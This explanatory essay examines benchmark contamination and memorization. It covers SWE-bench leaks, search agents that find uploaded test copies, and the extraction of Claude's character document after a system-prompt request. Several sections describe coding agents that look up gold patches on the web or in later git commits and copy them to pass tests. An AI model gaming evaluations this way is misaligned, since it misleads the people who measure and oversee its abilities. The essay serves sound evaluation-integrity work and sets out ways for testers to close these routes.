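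OpenAI first noticed this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was perhaps added around version 4.1 or 4.2. It could have learned that from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

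OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure was:

1. GPT-5 received the problem's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to find out what the tested model knew. It could vary the system prompt, the question and the "prefill", which is a set of opening words for the model's answer.
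3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the problem had appeared, and GPT-5 adapted its approach. The ratings ran from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published, one for each tested model.

Gemini's transcript is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave it only the ID "django__django-11099" and asked for the problem's text and the patch. Gemini got the text roughly right. Its patch, which changes the end of two patterns for checking usernames, matches the gold patch exactly apart from a missing header line, and even the line numbers are correct. (The number in the ID is that of the original change request on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned the connection there and not from a copy of the benchmark.)

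Claude's prompt concerned the astronomy library Astropy. GPT-5 described the issue as stopping an automatic conversion of "structured ndarrays into a mixin" and asked for the relevant code and the comment above it. Claude named the right file and function and reproduced a 13-word comment and four lines of code without an error. These lines are old Astropy code that the gold patch deletes, although OpenAI calls them the change that the fix introduced. GPT-5's question had already given the fix, which was to stop the conversion. So the transcript is good evidence that Claude had memorized a passage of Astropy, but not that it had memorized the solution. In a normal benchmark run, the project files would include the old code anyway.

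GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django problem and a hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It proposed two new lines that stop the program if the username or the password is missing. Three of the nine words of code in those lines ("username is None") were in the hint. The other six include the password condition, which wasn't in the hint.

OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 output "the exact gold patch", but the model put the patch's two lines in the wrong place. Django's fix first checks whether the username was passed under another field name, such as email, and stops only if it wasn't. GPT-5.2's version stops before checking, so it would reject some valid logins. The model may have remembered the lines but not their position, or it may have recalled the relevant function and worked out most of the change from the hint.

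### What the leak check could miss

The leak check would catch a prompt that contained the patch. It is less reliable for smaller clues, because OpenAI doesn't define "too much" or report how often the judge was wrong.

A questioner that knows the answer can also reveal information through its choice of questions. If each of GPT-5's 14 follow-up questions let the tested model infer one yes-or-no fact, the model could choose between 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible fixes. That could explain a short, conventional repair like GPT-5.2's, but it could hardly explain Claude's exact comment and code. Each published transcript contains one exchange, and OpenAI doesn't say whether earlier turns were still in the context.

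Some matches could also be good guesses selected from many attempts. GPT-5 had up to 7,500 attempts per model (15 turns on each of 500 problems), and some gold patches change only a line or two. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases the judges rated as strong, so outsiders can't compare that number with what good guessing would produce.

A better test would repeat the procedure on bugs fixed after the tested models' training cut-offs. Any strong cases there would have to come from leaks or good guesses. OpenAI did something similar when it applied its method to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. It found far fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. If GPT-5's hints had caused most of the results on Verified, they should have had a similar effect on Pro. But Pro has longer tasks, and a longer patch is harder to reproduce, whether from hints or from memory.

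The check therefore supports OpenAI's claim that the models had seen some of the material, mostly because readers can inspect Gemini's prompt. It is not enough to estimate how many answers the models knew or how much this raised their scores. It also doesn't rule out web search, because OpenAI doesn't state whether the tested models had search tools, and a search for the ID could have found Gemini's patch. A plain API request doesn't include a search tool, so memory is still the more likely explanation.

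*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) tested Claude models without a questioner that knew the answers, so a leaked patch can't explain its results. The models got so little information that finding the right files should have been logically impossible, yet they were six times better at it on SWE-bench Verified than on comparison benchmarks. Familiarity with well-known projects could explain part of that gap.

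### Test questions on Hugging Face

Search tools create a different problem, because anyone can upload a benchmark's questions and answers to the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested three of Perplexity's search agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to complete a task. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and looked among them for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets.

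The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table gives the share of questions for which an agent retrieved an apparent copy.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

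In an unusually clear case of context copying, Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam and chose the uploaded one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on the questions where it had found a copy than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is the same comparison as switching retrieval on and off, except that only one website is blocked.

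If the fall was 15 percentage points on 3.36% of the questions, it would lower the overall score by only about half a point. But Han and colleagues argue that a single point can change the ranking on a benchmark like this.

They acknowledge that their detector was crude. It flagged web addresses that contained "huggingface" and a short form of the benchmark's name, which for Humanity's Last Exam was "hle". It would have mistaken a dataset with "athletes" in its address for a copy of the exam, and missed copies under unrelated names or on other sites. Restricting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that later pages on other sites helped too. Canary strings didn't prevent the problem, because some people removed them before uploading copies.

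An agent may also find information about a question without finding the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: search results whose URLs reveal the benchmark's name or a question's ID, pages with the source passage behind a question, and pages with the answer. A detector that searches only for the answer would miss the source passage, even though that passage can make the question much easier.

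### Later commits in the project files

A coding agent may be able to find the answer without searching the web. Programmers usually keep a project's history in git, a program that stores each saved change as a "commit". For each SWE-bench problem, the testers reset the project to the commit before the fix. In September 2025, users reported that the later commits were still in the project's stored history and that agents had read the fixes there. The benchmark's maintainers said that their code for hiding later commits had failed. They believed that only recent models had exploited this, in a small share of runs, but they had no automatic way to check old runs.

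This leak is easy to overlook because it works offline. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that network isolation does not prevent it. If the files given to an open-weight model include the gold patch, the model could reproduce it exactly on a disconnected machine without having memorized any of it.

The maintainers removed the later commits from the benchmark's files and did further cleaning in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor. Deleting branches and tags, which are labels that point to commits, leaves the commits in storage, where an agent can still open them by their ID. The tester also has to delete the stored commits and check that none are left.

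*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes such a check, which stopped 12 runs before the agent started because the cleaning had failed. In five other runs, the agent opened older commits that had changed a file the gold patch also changes. Those commits were part of the project's legitimate history, so the researchers could not remove them without changing the task.

The original repair did not cover every version of the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that later commits remained in SWE-bench Multilingual because the cleaning code worked only for Python projects. The problem descriptions also contained the numbers of the original change requests, which agents could use to find the right commit. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested eight models on 300 problems before and after removing the commits, and no model scored higher after the removal. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points, or 24 problems, and Qwen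 3.6-flash by 2 points, or six problems. A drop of six problems could be luck, but if cleaning had no effect and there were no ties, all eight scores would fall by chance only about once in 256 attempts.

SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 because models seemed to have memorized less of it, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that its public files could still contain later commits. In October, *Arctic-SWE* also found later commits in them. An agent could score well on Pro by reading fixes it had never seen in training.

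### Agents that look up the fix

By 2026, developers were reporting that agents often looked for existing fixes. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without telling the auditor which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost verbatim. In 9%, it took the fix from the stored history. The agent had retrieved 63% of the successful solutions. One agent in the study found a web page with a benchmark's hidden tests and gold patch.

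Cursor then removed the project history and blocked nearly all network access. Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, although the auditor's figures imply that retrieved fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1). If nothing else changed, the model still solved about three quarters of the problems whose fixes it had previously looked up. The restricted test can't show whether it worked them out or recalled them from training.

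The results on SWE-bench Multilingual suggest that newer models depend more on this access:

| Model, at its highest setting | Normal access | Restricted access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Opus seems to have improved by almost 15 points in two versions with normal access, but it improved by 6 with restricted access. Some of the difference may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor also has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it reports that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

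Blocking either web search or project history can lead agents to try the other. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes cleaning the local history, then reports that an agent tried unsuccessfully to download the Django project and search its commits for the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) likewise warns that blocking only one of them is insufficient.

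But access doesn't always lead to copying. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) let coding agents use the web and checked their runs by hand. Web requests made up less than 1% of tool calls, and the researchers found no case of an agent looking up the answer. The wording of the task also matters. In Cursor's tests, models made more attempts to find the fix when told to keep working without stopping.

### Records that separate the explanations

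Suppose an agent submits a patch identical to the gold patch. A tester can check each possible source separately:

| Possible source | What to inspect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The web | Tool log, including the text of fetched pages | Block network access |
| The project files | Log of commands and their output | Delete later commits and check that they are gone |
| The tester | Every prompt, including hidden instructions, prefills and earlier turns | Remove prompts that overlap with the answer |

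A tool log should include the text of fetched pages as well as their addresses, because a harmless-looking page may quote the fix. Reading thousands of logs by hand is slow, so NIST, the US standards institute, gives AI reviewers a list of known shortcuts and examples of what to count. Its review of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security tasks, found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with an answer from the web and one in which o3 did.

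Removing the sources before a test is more reliable than working out afterwards what happened. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the independent evaluator Epoch AI, describes tests that combine two of the measures by blocking network access and removing project history from after the bug report. Cursor's restricted test was slightly less strict because agents could still download software packages from approved sites, and these may include a newer release of the same project with the bug already fixed.

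Testers need to check prompts for more than the whole patch. When judging GPT-5.2's answer, a tester should exclude "username is None", which was already in the prompt, and assess only the rest. A word-overlap test would miss a paraphrase of the fix, so someone also has to compare meanings. Claude's prompt would fail that comparison because it gave away the fix, though it didn't reveal the wording of the old code.

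Even with all three sources removed, a model that produces an identical patch could have either remembered it or solved the problem independently. Arbitrary details can help distinguish the two. One SWE-bench problem, from the code checker pylint, has tests that require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A programmer might choose that name by chance, but a model that keeps choosing the original names across many problems has probably seen the later code.

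Testers of search agents face the opposite difficulty, because an agent may answer from memory and use the web only to confirm its answer. LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark that The Decoder describes, therefore uses questions about obscure facts from the last 90 days. Human testers did about as well on it as on BrowseComp, an older search benchmark, but the models' scores dropped.

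## Claude's character document: trained in or supplied in a hidden prompt

SWE-bench's gold patches are public, so a tester can compare a model's output with the original. Richard Weiss had no original to check against when he got Claude Opus 4.5 to output a long text about Claude's character in late 2025, and nobody outside Anthropic could say whether such a document existed.

Willison (2025) quotes Weiss's account in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. On the day Anthropic released the model, Weiss asked it for its system prompt. He was used to Claude models making up sections at the beginning of that prompt, but this time several answers included a section called "soul_overview", which sounded unusually specific. He pursued it and got about 14,000 tokens on Claude's values, its duties to users and its own nature.

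Anthropic might have trained Claude on this text or inserted it into the context as a hidden instruction. Claude might instead have made it all up.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Repeated answers | Other Claude models | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Practically identical | Can output the text if they get the same instruction | Near-perfect copy |
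| Training | Stable, with small slips | Can output it only if they trained on it | Close, with errors and gaps |
| Invention | Different wording and content each time | Output other texts | No original exists |

Invention is the easiest of these explanations to test, because invented text should differ greatly from one answer to the next. Training and a hidden prompt are much harder to tell apart. A few small errors are only weak evidence of memorization, because a model may also copy a hidden prompt imperfectly if the prompt includes an instruction to keep the text secret, or if a filter interferes with long quotations. A strongly memorized text can also come out almost without error, as Llama 3.1 70B's copy of Harry Potter did.

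### Ten regenerations

Weiss regenerated one answer ten times and found only one difference, a dropped parenthetical. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* omits this and reports that the text was exactly the same each time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the answer had 1,000 tokens. Ten regenerations would then total 10,000 tokens, with one deviation. If Claude had been inventing the text, and the most likely token at each step had a probability of 99%, about 100 of those tokens would have been different. Each change could also have altered the rest of the answer. A probability of 99% is very high for invented prose, so this much agreement is good evidence against invention.

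The calculation assumes that the sampling was random. With greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, whether or not it invented the text. The dropped parenthetical suggests some randomness, although small numerical differences between servers can also cause such a slip. Regenerated answers also share the earlier turns of the conversation, so if Claude had already output the passage there, it could have copied its own invention ten times. Using a new conversation for each sample avoids this problem.

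According to Gizmodo, Reddit users got snippets with identical wording. They had different accounts, so the text can't have come from Weiss's saved memory or uploaded files. A snippet is evidence of this only if the user hadn't pasted that part of Weiss's text into the prompt. But a hidden instruction that Anthropic sent to everyone would also have produced matching snippets.

The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* describes how Weiss had several instances of Claude reconstruct the full document together. This fits memory somewhat better than copying, since a model with the whole text in its context should be able to repeat it from start to finish. But limits on answer length or occasional refusals could also have made several attempts necessary.

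Combining answers removes independent errors but not shared ones. If five instances each have an independent 80% chance of producing the right word, a majority vote gets it right about 94% of the time. But the instances all have the same weights, so if training left a wrong word in the model's memory, all five will tend to output it and the error will survive the vote. Agreement between instances therefore measures how stable the text is, not how accurate it is.

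### Other Claude models

Weiss couldn't get the document from Claude Opus 4, an earlier model. *Heiliger Dankgesang*, an essay from December 2025, likewise reports that, as far as anyone could tell, only Opus 4.5 had a copy in its weights.

This comparison is most useful for testing a subtler version of invention, in which the model composes the text from its usual style and its knowledge of Anthropic. Two Claude models are similar in both, so they might write similar paragraphs about safety and helpfulness. If a tester gives both models the same opening words and only Opus 4.5 continues with the recovered text, the continuation doesn't simply follow from the prompt, unlike the medical abbreviations in Pythia's case.

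Comparing the two models is less useful for ruling out a hidden instruction, because a company can give each model different instructions. A tester would have to know that both models had received the same ones, and an outsider can't know this.

### An API request with no system prompt

The text Weiss recovered is too long to have been part of the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Opus 4.5. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the document that Anthropic later released at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of that prompt. The prompt is therefore about 3,500 tokens at most, a quarter of the length of the recovered text. The text could still have come from a second instruction that Anthropic didn't publish.

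A tester can send a request through the API with no system prompt. If Claude still outputs the document, the instructions that a chat app adds can't be the source. But as with the novels, the company could add text to the request on its own servers.

The number of input tokens is another check, as it was in Claude's Harry Potter run. If the tester sends 20 tokens and the API reports about 20, the company has not added a 14,000-token document, or at least has not counted it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the app's instructions might contain words that help Claude recall the document. Without them, Claude could fail even if the text is in its weights.

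A control with known text would make the test more informative. The tester could paste the recovered document into the system prompt, ask Claude to repeat it, and count the errors. If Claude made two errors per 10,000 tokens with the document in the prompt and 60 without it, ordinary copying from a hidden prompt would be a poor explanation for the higher error rate. A hidden prompt that also told Claude to keep the text secret might still explain it, so the tester would also have to try several such instructions.

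All of this could have made training the most likely explanation, but it couldn't have settled the question, because only Anthropic had the weights, the records of what its servers put into the context, and the original document.

Somebody at Anthropic had to confirm that Claude's character document existed, but outsiders depend less on the developer when a model is open. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose developers published all its training data. The researchers gave the model only the tokens that open a user's turn in a conversation, so the prompt contained none of the text they were looking for. They then compared the outputs with the 939,000 examples from its supervised training, using numerical representations of meaning. Closeness in meaning doesn't establish a verbatim match, but anyone can look up the training example and compare the wording.

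### What Anthropic confirmed

Weiss had at first considered that the text might be a hallucination, and readers online asked how accurate a document extracted this way could be. Willison held off reporting the story because nobody had confirmed it. He published it on 2 December 2025, after Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote on X that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. The training included supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples of the output its developers want.

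Askell added that the extractions weren't always completely accurate, but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Her statement rules out the possibility that Claude made up the whole text. It also establishes that Claude was trained on the document and so could have stored it in its weights.

She didn't say that the document was absent from the context when Weiss ran his tests, so her statement doesn't rule out a hidden prompt as well as training. Having both is unlikely, because a company that has trained a model on a document has less reason to send the same 14,000 tokens with every request. The inaccuracies she mentioned are also what one would expect from imperfect recall.

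Employees had nicknamed the text the "soul doc", and Askell said that Claude had clearly picked up on the name. The Decoder reported that the recovered text was headed "Anthropic Guidelines". Claude may therefore have learned the nickname from other training material that discussed the document.

Anthropic has since described such material in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which explains a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes documents about Claude's constitution, as Anthropic now calls the text, and stories about AI systems that behave accordingly. The model in training then learns from them as it would from ordinary web pages. Anthropic has applied the paper's techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, which fits Weiss's success with Opus 4.5 and failure with Opus 4.

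Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They found that models that remembered more facts from the constitution also did better on open questions about values and on a test of whether they would resort to blackmail. They take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of the content. These results concern memory of facts rather than wording, so they don't show how much of the text a model can reproduce verbatim.

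One of their experiments shows how text can pass from a context into a model's weights. Claude rewrote training answers about ethical dilemmas with the relevant section of the constitution in its context. If it copied a phrase from that section into an answer, a model trained on the answer could memorize the phrase. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, also says that Claude uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data. Training and context are rival explanations for the text that Weiss saw, but a sentence in it may have been copied from a context into training data and then memorized.

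### Comparison with the published constitution

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published the full text of Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), *Claude's Constitution*. Its opening paragraphs closely resemble the recovered ones. In both texts, a sentence describing Anthropic's strategy as a "calculated bet" ends with the same 32 words on why companies that care about safety should be among the leaders. Both also include the same reference to another Anthropic page, "(see our core views)".

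A match of that length can't be chance. Claude also can't have found the published version on the web, because Weiss recovered his text weeks before that version was published. But a hidden prompt would have contained the same sentence, so the match confirms that the document was real but doesn't show how it reached the output.

The differences are harder to interpret:

| Recovered text, 2025 | Published text, 2026 |
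|---|---|
| "develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| "lacks the skills to translate good values" | "lack the wisdom to translate good values" |
| "for both Anthropic and for the world" | "both for Anthropic and for the world" |
| "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue" | "central to Anthropic's commercial success" |

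Any of these differences could be a recall error or a revision. Askell had said in December that she was still working on the document, and Anima, which runs a public archive of the constitution's versions, describes the text used to train Opus 4.5 as an early iteration. The new mission statement looks like a deliberate change. An editor might have moved "both" to make the sentence more grammatical, but a model could also have swapped the two words. Only the version that Opus 4.5 trained on could show which happened.

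Potkalitsky points out in *What We Learned When Claude's Soul Document Leaked* that the word "revenue" appears six times in the recovered text. Some readers later suspected that Claude had added the commercial language. For the sentence quoted above, at least, revision is the simpler explanation, because the published text makes much the same point more diplomatically.

Readers had a better case with explicit content. The recovered text lets operators, the companies that build products on Claude, adjust how Claude handles such material. Some readers argued that Anthropic would never have written this because its terms of use prohibited sexual content. If Claude added the passage, that would favour memory over copying, since a model copying from its context may drop or paraphrase sentences but is unlikely to insert a new rule. But the passage could also have come from an early draft.

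The published constitution is about two and a half times as long as the recovered text. Anthropic may have written the extra 21,000 tokens or more after training Opus 4.5, or Claude may have failed to recall some of them. Repeated sampling can't show which happened, because a section that Claude never outputs leaves no visible gap.

The test has also become harder to repeat with newer models. Weiss's text and the published constitution are both on the web, where search tools can find them and crawlers can collect them for training. A later Claude model that recites the constitution may have learned it from Anthropic's training documents or from a public copy, and a model from another company could have memorized it too.
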